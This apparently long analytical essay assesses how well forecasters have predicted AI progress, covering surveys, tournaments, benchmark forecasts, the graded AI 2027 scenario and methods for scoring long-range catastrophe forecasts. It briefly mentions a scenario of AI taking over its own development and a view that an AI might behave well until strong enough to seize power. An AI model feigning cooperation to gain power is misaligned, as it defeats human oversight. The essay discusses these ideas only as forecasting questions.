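Asterisk suggests that respondents partly answer with a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as "about six years" for something hard but feasible. The median date for a milestone was three years later in the second survey than in the first, although six years had passed and AI had improved a lot. In 2016, six years happened to be about right for several milestones.

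From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran contests to forecast AI performance on benchmarks. In the first, forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, to be about 13% by mid-2022, but it reached 50%. They overestimated progress, however, in making image recognition resist deliberately altered pictures.

### The 2022 tournament

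The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. Hadshar explains that the organisers wanted them to give persuasive reasons as well as accurate numbers. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

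Four of the settled AI questions produced large surprises. These are the probabilities each group had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
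| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecast for the Olympiad was close to the 8% that Paul Christiano gave in his bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems earned full marks a year after the first gold.

The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology.

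The two groups did about equally well over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The "no change" rule did well because many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. It would have failed badly on AI benchmarks, where scores were rising fast.

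Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. The Forecasting Research Institute reports weak evidence that these medians were more accurate than assuming no change, and no evidence that they were more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

The organisers had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views on long-run risk to believe, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the probability of various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero. A modest link may still exist, because a score on 38 questions, several of which depended on the same events, is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls any correlation towards zero. But this record supports neither those who worry about catastrophe nor those who doubt it.

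### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest's survey drew 421 people, most of them through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three quarters said they had some experience in AI, though mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

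Epoch AI compared their forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer, and the last column shows how many of those ranges did:

| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
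| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Taken together, 77% of the ranges contained the result, which is close to the intended 80% and much better than the ranges Carlini collected. Only about a third of respondents gave ranges, though, and they may have been the more careful ones. (The OSWorld share may also refer to the answer before Epoch revised it.)

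The median forecast for FrontierMath was very close to the actual result, partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. OpenAI announced its model o3 while the survey was open, and the best known score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was around 30% too low, and the median afterwards was around 10% too high.

Some respondents ignored the trend in scores on Cybench, a hacking test. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores because doing so would attract scrutiny.

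Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Many reasoned that companies were training hard for this test and that scores usually rise quickly once they have started to climb. That reasoning was sensible, and Epoch is still puzzled that scores didn't get closer to 90%. But 88% was a demanding forecast, because all the models in Epoch's own tests had together solved only 87% of the problems.

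The survey also covered OpenAI's ratings of dangerous abilities. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, 65% that it would do the same for autonomy, and 30% that it would raise the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks from medium to high. All three ratings rose. These median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as always saying 50%, though three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' skill. On the CBRN question, many respondents rightly doubted that AI would invent new threats but overlooked the other way to reach "high", which was giving real help to people with only basic training.

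The largest error was for revenue, which was nearly twice the forecast. The forecast started from a combined $4.7 billion for the three companies, but that total used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. Revenue actually grew 4.8 times, so the outdated starting figure explains roughly half of the error, measured as a ratio, and faster growth explains the rest.

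Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark results slightly less accurately than those who expected such machines later, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time. This result does not discredit either group's dates, because a person can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks are a poor guide to when AI will replace workers.

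### *AI 2027* after one year

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario by comparing its pace with that of real events. A pace of 1 means that a quantity moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. They calculated the pace for 15 numerical predictions about 2025, sorted these into categories and averaged the categories, which gave an overall pace of about 0.65.

They then applied the slower pace to the rest of the scenario's timeline. In the scenario, AI takes over its own development during 2027, a year that began 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeover would start at the end of 2027 and last until mid-2029. When they also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the period moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

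The result depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo reasonably prefer to weight by category, because computing power is a less direct sign of what AI can do. At a pace of 84%, however, the takeover of AI development would start around May 2027, about seven months earlier than under their weighting.

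An average of 65% also hides how much the predictions differed:

- OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion four months after the scenario's leading company got there.
- The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
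- METR's 80% time horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of one curve from the authors' model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.
- AI's contribution to research speed was behind, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of what it was when the story began.

The last of these is more a correction to the starting point than a sign of slow progress. If AI research speeds up mainly because of AI's own contribution, that contribution could matter more for 2027 than all the other quantities combined, but an average gives it no extra weight.

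The authors judged most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 to be on pace, including its description of coding agents that work more like employees than assistants, though these verdicts are less firm. They concede that one passage, about how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true when they published it. The scenario also overestimated the leading company's advantage, putting it three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The authors now put the lead at two months or less.

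The pace has since risen to between 70% and 90%, according to the group's August update, which Benjamin Todd cites in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He adds that the largest AI company in the scenario was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

A pace below 100% doesn't show that the authors overestimated AI, since they had presented *AI 2027* as a fast scenario.

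### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks the same people new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. The median expert expects that by 2030 AI will use 7% of US electricity, assist with 18% of work hours and provide daily companionship to 15% of adults. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part, and one early round had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (LEAP, 2025).

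Todd is on the panel and has compared several forecasts with events up to October 2026, most of them from LEAP:

| Question | Forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
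| METR's 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90bn (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |

All five forecasts were too low, some by a lot. But only the question about work tasks had reached its deadline when Todd wrote. A forecast of a record score can prove too low at any time, but it can't prove too high until the deadline. An early count therefore tends to show a larger share of underestimates than a final one. Todd thinks one of his own forecasts, that revenue at the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out to be too high.

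The 94% score on FrontierMath also presumably comes from the corrected version of the benchmark, while panellists in 2025 were forecasting scores on the old one. The old version had so many wrong answers that a score of 94% would hardly have been possible. The forecast was still too low, because scores on the old version had already reached 40% a year before the deadline.

### The 5% forecast for a Millennium Problem

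The most striking miss was on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one before 2026. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in November that, in the summer, top human and AI forecasters had given AI a 5% chance of solving one that year.

Alexander names neither the panel nor the exact question, so nobody can properly score the 5% forecast he reports. It does fit other forecasts from the time. The median LEAP expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. A summary on the website Aigazine gives 20% by 2030. Spread evenly over the years, that is 4% or 5% a year. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey he cites, the median answer from more than 1,000 AI researchers was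 about 2054.

Few of these people thought AI would never do it, but the speed surprised them. In November 2025, forecasters on a Metaculus question by isinlor (2020) gave a 38% chance that the next Millennium Problem to be solved would be solved by AI.

AI companies and their staff have since announced proofs of three of the problems:

On 8 September, OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* describes a dispute over credit, in which two mathematicians who had worked on the problem for about a year accuse OpenAI of racing to scoop them. OpenAI denies that it had access to their work.

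In October, OpenAI announced a solution to the Yang–Mills problem from particle physics. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) reports that five specialists, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, are examining the 1,147-page text.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the **Riemann hypothesis**, a conjecture about prime numbers. He had developed the proof with Claude. According to Inc. Russia, it ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and had passed a series of independent technical checks by 27 November.

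The Riemann proof has the strongest support. Port, in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, reports that several independent mathematicians and the Mathlib Initiative, which checks such proofs, have jointly confirmed it. Researchers have less confidence in the Navier–Stokes proof, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, which cites the BBC. The Clay Institute has not recognised any of the three proofs. Its rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and then a two-year wait.

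Whether the 5% forecast failed depends on the question's wording. Under LEAP's phrase, "solve or substantially assist", the Riemann proof would almost certainly count. It would not yet count under Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), because Alpöge set the initial strategy and no journal has published the result. In June 2026, the median forecast from that question's 17 forecasters was December 2035. A question that required the Clay prize by the end of the year would resolve No whatever AI had done.

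If the answer is Yes, a 5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90 and a log score of −3.0. One such miss would prove little, but this one followed several others in the same direction.

### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

Todd argues that over 18 months almost everyone expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. He finds that AI experts did better than superforecasters and the public, who were furthest off. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. The 2022 tournament and Steinhardt's first contest support his argument on test scores.

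Forecasts of AI progress have not always been too low, even for test scores. AI Digest's respondents and *AI 2027* both predicted higher scores on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 than models reached. Epoch's analyst wrote in May 2025 that FrontierMath scores would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, but the highest score was 40.7%.

Forecasts about AI have often been too high when they concerned things other than test results. AI Digest's respondents expected public concern to more than quadruple, but it rose by less than half. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, predicted in 2016 that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. In an interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI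 Would Do* (2026), he calls this "way early". Cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and he had assumed that all radiologists worked like a former student of his, who only interpreted scans.

Musk and Hinton gave confident opinions rather than probabilities, and Musk had a commercial interest in his, but more careful forecasters have made similar errors. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

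Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that predictions that AI would get much better came true, while predictions that it would transform the world so far have not. Revenue doesn't fit this division, because it is a real-world quantity that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated, and the share of work tasks done with AI doesn't fit either. It may be more accurate to say that forecasts have been too low for what AI companies can build and sell, and too high for changes that also need hospitals, regulators or voters to act differently. As Todd points out, most forecasters did not expect large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right.

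### Why forecasts of test scores ran low

One explanation is that superforecasters are in the habit of expecting little to change, because they earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, where usually nothing dramatic happens. That habit works well on other subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions in which crowd forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, though with systematic bias in some important areas. Crowds have had less of an advantage on AI, according to figures in Asterisk. The Metaculus crowd beat Laplace's rule by an average of 1.25 points across 1,373 yes/no questions, but by only 0.88 points on the 56 about AI.

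The 2022 tournament is the best evidence for this explanation, because the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both AI and climate technologies such as hydrogen. Knowing less about AI would not explain their greater caution about hydrogen.

People with quite different training also tend to expect growth to level off. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes a team at the Wharton business school that fitted curves to METR's time horizons in early 2026 and predicted a slowdown. The next model's time horizon was far above their curve. Official forecasts of solar power made the same mistake year after year. All such growth must slow eventually, but forecasters can't work out from that fact when it will slow.

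Extending the trend would have helped, but forecasters would still have had to choose which trend to extend. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and new ones. That was a reasonable way to handle his uncertainty, but his forecasts were too low because the faster trend continued. Detailed models can fail for a similar reason. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that two well-known models of when AGI would arrive gave dates that were too late because their estimates of yearly growth in effective computing power, which combines spending, better chips and better algorithms, were too low.

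Stale starting figures explain less. They account for about half of the revenue error in AI Digest's survey, and the researchers in Grace's 2022 survey clearly forecast worse because they didn't know what AI could already do. But a bad starting figure can also push forecasts up. AI Digest's starting figure for FrontierMath was higher than Epoch's own tests supported.

Many of the misses also have a common cause. All four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But if an AI good enough for Olympiad gold was bound to do well on the other three tests, the chance of all four was the 2.3% they gave the gold medal, or about 1 in 43. In that case, the superforecasters made one bad miss rather than four. The items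 on Todd's list are related in a similar way, since he blames his errors largely on one question, whether the post-2024 trend would continue.

Counted this way, there have been perhaps two or three separate surprises since 2021. It would not be unusual for an unbiased forecaster to be surprised two or three times in the same direction, but this is harder to excuse in people who had seen the earlier surprises and could have adjusted. Alexander reports that some experts deny there is any problem to explain.

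The verdict also depends on who chooses the forecasts, because anyone can find examples that overestimated or underestimated progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions and counts one of five settled ones as correct. The other four all overestimated progress, including Hinton's and Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Boys Who Cried AI, a collection of failed predictions, goes back to the 1950s and includes the novelist Vernor Vinge's 1993 claim that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. *2025 in AI predictions* also includes underestimates, such as Jessica Taylor's 2023 guess that language models would still fail at a kind of word puzzle that is easy for people, which she has since marked as wrong.

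AI Digest's survey is a fairer test, because its organisers fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers and every numerical question has now reached its deadline. Five of the seven numerical results were above the median forecast and two were below. If each result had been equally likely to fall above or below the median, five or more would have been above it 23% of the time, so the survey shows at most a mild tendency to guess low. But its respondents expected faster progress than almost anyone else, so their record can't be used to defend the superforecasters, who gave the Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance.

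## Judging forecasts whose outcomes are decades away

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave a 9% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 1% chance of human extinction, while the median expert gave 20% and 6%. These figures cover all causes, and the two groups disagreed most about AI. Nobody can score these forecasts for decades, or at all if humans go extinct. Participants' accuracy on short-run questions doesn't show which group to believe, because it had almost no correlation with their views on catastrophe.

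Until a disaster happens, people who dismiss the risk score better than people who estimate it correctly. Sempere gives the example of a disaster with a 2% chance of happening each year. In each year without a disaster, someone who correctly says 2% gets a slightly worse Brier score than someone who says 0%. There is a 67% chance that 20 years will pass without a disaster, leaving the second person with the better record. When a disaster does happen, the first person's advantage in that one year makes up for 99 years without one.

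### Records that already span decades

Most old forecasts are little help because vague wording can make it impossible to judge whether they came true, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains. Predicted dates for human-level AI are at least specific. In *How We’re Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 such predictions from 1950 onwards. They reduced each to a single year, for instance by taking the middle of a range, and found that gaps of fifty years between predictions were common.

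Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular theories about the dates people predict for AI. The first is that people expect AI near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. This theory fit poorly, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The second, that AI is always predicted to be about twenty years away, had some support, as 21 of 62 "expert" predictions and 13 of 33 others were for dates 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were no different from non-expert ones, and that both resembled 15 predictions that had already failed.

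Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was wrong because they had misread a spreadsheet column, as Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The column recorded how people had reached their predictions, not whether they were experts. Ray Kurzweil and at least four others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the data. In the new grouping, researchers working specifically on AGI put it 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The data are sparse, but they no longer support the claim that expertise makes no difference.

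The comparison with failed predictions is also weak. By 2012, only predictions of dates before 2012 could have failed, so the failed group could hardly include anyone who had expected a long wait.

A predicted date that keeps moving back does not prove bad reasoning. If AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, the median wait is always 20 years, however long people have already waited. A forecaster who said "twenty years" in 1970, 1990 and 2010 could have been consistent, although four decades without success should have made her doubt the 3.4% estimate.

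Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, report on a rarer kind of record, with probabilities, deadlines and outcomes. In 1988 and 1997, 13 and 34 forecasters estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The last of the 25-year deadlines passed in 2022. These are the average Brier scores over all three periods:

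| Topic | Specialists | Other forecasters | Always stating the overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation closed more than half of the gap between the simple rule and a perfect score, and the other forecasters closed a quarter. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage. The 25-year nuclear forecasts also distinguished well between events that happened and events that didn't. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, which covers the same research, reports an AUC of 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists. AUC is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't.

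This is evidence that people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but there is less of it than the statistics suggest. The main test treats 126 combinations of country, starting year and period as separate questions, although only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. AI has changed much faster than national borders, and even for borders, the study's fitted curves suggest that forecasts looking about 50 years ahead would be no better than saying 50%.

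The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war, and their answers show how much a long-range record can depend on one event. Proliferation specialists gave war a 5% chance within ten years and 11% within 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. No nuclear war occurred, so the specialists scored better, 0.01 against the others' 0.06. If war had broken out by 2007, they would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. Their better record also doesn't help in choosing between the two groups' longer forecasts, because these were almost the same for 50 years (29% and 30%) and for 100 years (40% and 42%).

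### Early indicators

An observer can judge a long-range view before its outcome is known by scoring what it implies about the next few years. Suppose she trusts two views of AI equally. One gives a milestone an 80% chance of happening by 2028 and the other gives it 30%. If it happens, Bayes' rule raises her weight on the first view from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. If it doesn't, the weight falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.7), or 22%.

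If the first view is right, about four independent milestones like this should raise its weight to 90%. But if the two views imply probabilities of 80% and 75% for each milestone, she would need about 310.

The dispute over AI catastrophe seems closer to the second case. A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quotes the institute's finding that the participants most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators. They still drew different conclusions about extinction.

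Some views about AI imply almost nothing that can be checked in advance. If someone expects an AI to cooperate until it is strong enough to seize power, years of good behaviour are as likely on that view as on a sceptic's, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the evidence favours neither. Sempere thinks this lack of early tests is why a series of conversations in late 2021 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, did not lead to a string of $100,000 bets.

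Indicators are more useful for judging when powerful AI will arrive. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend choosing indicators in advance. They say people who expect powerful AI to take a long time should reconsider if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Forecasters also have to state beforehand how likely each event would be if their view were correct. Otherwise, they can claim afterwards that they expected it.

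### Checking a model's inputs

Some long-range forecasts come from models whose inputs people can measure long before the forecast date. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published Bio Anchors, which estimated the computation needed to train an AGI. She averaged five guesses, based on comparisons such as the computing capacity of the human brain, and worked out when developers could afford that much computation. Her central date was in the 2050s.

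*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's inputs with later data from Epoch AI. She was fairly close on how fast spending would grow and computation would get cheaper. She left out the growing length of training runs. Her largest error was about algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same result with less computation. She expected efficiency to improve by 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%.

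On Epoch's figures, real computation grew 3.6-fold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective computation grew about 10.7-fold a year. With Cotra's 30% annual efficiency growth, it would have grown only 4.7-fold. In a simplified calculation that assumes AGI needs a billion times the starting year's effective computation, reaching that level would take 8.7 years at the first rate and 13.4 at the second.

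The error came from relying on one easy task. Cotra's main source had tested six image-recognition models and found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress towards AGI, because researchers can improve more quickly on a narrow task with a clear score. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. She had warned readers that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

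So people could find fault with a forecast date in the 2050s 25 years before it arrives. They can't confirm a date this way, because nobody has data on how much computation AGI needs or whether more computation would be enough. If computation kept growing 10.7-fold a year, a thousandfold error in the estimated requirement would move the date by only about three years. But if growth slowed sharply before developers reached the requirement, the same error could move the date by decades.

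### Consistency checks

Anyone can check whether a set of forecasts is consistent before the outcomes are known. For example, the probability of AGI by 2030 can't exceed the probability of AGI by 2040. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, and a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2040 if AGI arrives by then, her overall probability of catastrophe by 2040 must be at least 10%.

Risks also accumulate over time, so a constant 1% chance of nuclear war each year comes to 63% over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Someone who gives 1% for each year and 1% for the century has made a mistake. Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters who gave an event at least 10% over five years usually raised that figure too little for longer periods. The nuclear specialists, who were also the most accurate, came closest to the formula. But the formula assumes a constant risk, so a forecaster who expects the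 risk to fall can reasonably depart from it.

Forecasts can also depend heavily on the format of the question. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. That is like saying 5% in one format and one in 20 million in the other. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible to this effect, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

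The dates AI researchers forecast also depend on the question they are asked. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Employers would need time to adopt such machines, but 69 years seems a very long time for that.

As with coherent betting prices, passing all these checks doesn't make a forecast accurate.

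### Scores that need no outcome

Reciprocal scoring compares a forecast with another group's forecast instead of the missing outcome. The organisers randomly divide forecasters into groups and ask each group to predict the other's median. A forecaster who says 10% when the other group's median is 14% gets a squared error of 0.04², or 0.0016. She doesn't know the other group's answers, but she knows they are trying to predict her group's median too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

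In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested this method on questions with checkable answers. People scored this way were as accurate as people scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. The study's 1,284 participants answered ten forecasting questions, according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), which cautions that they may have had more reason to be truthful than two equally skilled groups predicting each other would.

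The experiment can't show that the method works where nobody gets feedback. Suppose both groups privately give an AI catastrophe 10%, but each expects the other to say 2% because that is the respectable answer. Both then say 2% and get perfect scores. A forecaster with good evidence that nobody else has seen would also get a worse score by using it, because it can't change what the others say.

The organisers of the 2022 tournament used a related measure, asking participants to predict the forecasts of other superforecasters and experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the 20% of superforecasters who did this best put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the 20% who did it worst. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. This may be because people who understand their opponents' arguments see less danger. But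 people also tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone with an unusually high estimate would predict the others badly, even if her estimate was correct.

The Bayesian truth serum gives minority opinions a better chance. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asks each person for her own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. In its simplest form, the score is

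ln(actual share/predicted share),

where the predicted share is an average of everyone's predictions. There is also a separate reward for predicting the shares accurately. Suppose 30% of respondents say that AI will probably cause a catastrophe, but the average prediction was 20%. Those respondents score ln(0.3/0.2), or +0.41, and the other 70% score ln(0.7/0.8), or −0.13.

Honesty is the best strategy because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who expects a catastrophe will usually think that view is more common than other people think it is, so she expects them to underestimate how common it is. Her true opinion is therefore her best answer, even if she believes she is in the minority. The method assumes many respondents who start from the same general beliefs and differ only in what they have learned.

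A related method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. MIT News reports that it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting on topics such as US state capitals, skin diagnoses and art prices. It works on state capitals because some respondents know the answer. Many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg also know that others make this mistake, so "Harrisburg" is a more common answer than people predict.

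With AI catastrophe, there may be no such informed minority. Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* counts it as a big advantage that organisers can apply the method to almost any topic, since they never need to learn the truth. But the method also produces an answer when no respondent knows anything useful. An opinion can be surprisingly popular merely because its supporters have kept quiet about it.

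### Whether probabilities of catastrophe should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine. An insurer can justify a probability by counting past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no established theory, so its probability rests only on the forecaster's judgement. A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions doesn't help much, because it can't show whether she can tell a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

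The 2022 tournament gives this argument some support. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks seriously. About half of the experts dropped out. Different experts might therefore have given quite different forecasts. Choosing forecasters by their records doesn't solve the problem, since Sempere says his own group of successful forecasters expects more radical change from AI than the tournament's superforecasters did. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* concludes that the tournament's long-range forecasts are more like opinion polls.

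Defenders of these forecasts reply that every decision implies a probability, whether or not anyone states it. Suppose a safety rule costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a $20 trillion loss. The rule is worth its cost if the probability of that loss is above 0.1%, because 0.001 × 0.5 × $20 trillion is $10 billion. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the probability were lower, but nobody can challenge that number unless officials state it.

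The reply is correct, but a decision implies only that the probability is above or below some threshold. How much the unreliability matters depends on where that threshold lies. Suppose estimates of the risk run from 0.4% to 32%, like the tournament's figures for extinction from all causes. The $10 billion rule is worth its cost at either end, so a more precise estimate within that range wouldn't change the decision. A rule that costs $500 billion for the same benefit has a threshold of 5%, so whether it is worthwhile depends on which estimate is right. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest against costly measures. Even for the $10 billion rule, the calculation assumes that the whole range isn't too high, and the effect of asking for odds gives some reason to doubt that.

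Sarma and colleagues suggest relying less on the probabilities. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and governments could prepare for early AGI the same way. In their report, which language models drafted and researchers revised, they recommend basing each measure on the evidence relevant to it. For example, governments could help displaced workers once they see effects on the job market, and tighten security as AI systems become more capable. This helps with measures that can wait, but officials still need at least a rough view of how likely the danger is to decide how much to spend on preparations that can't.

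### Forecasts that change what they predict

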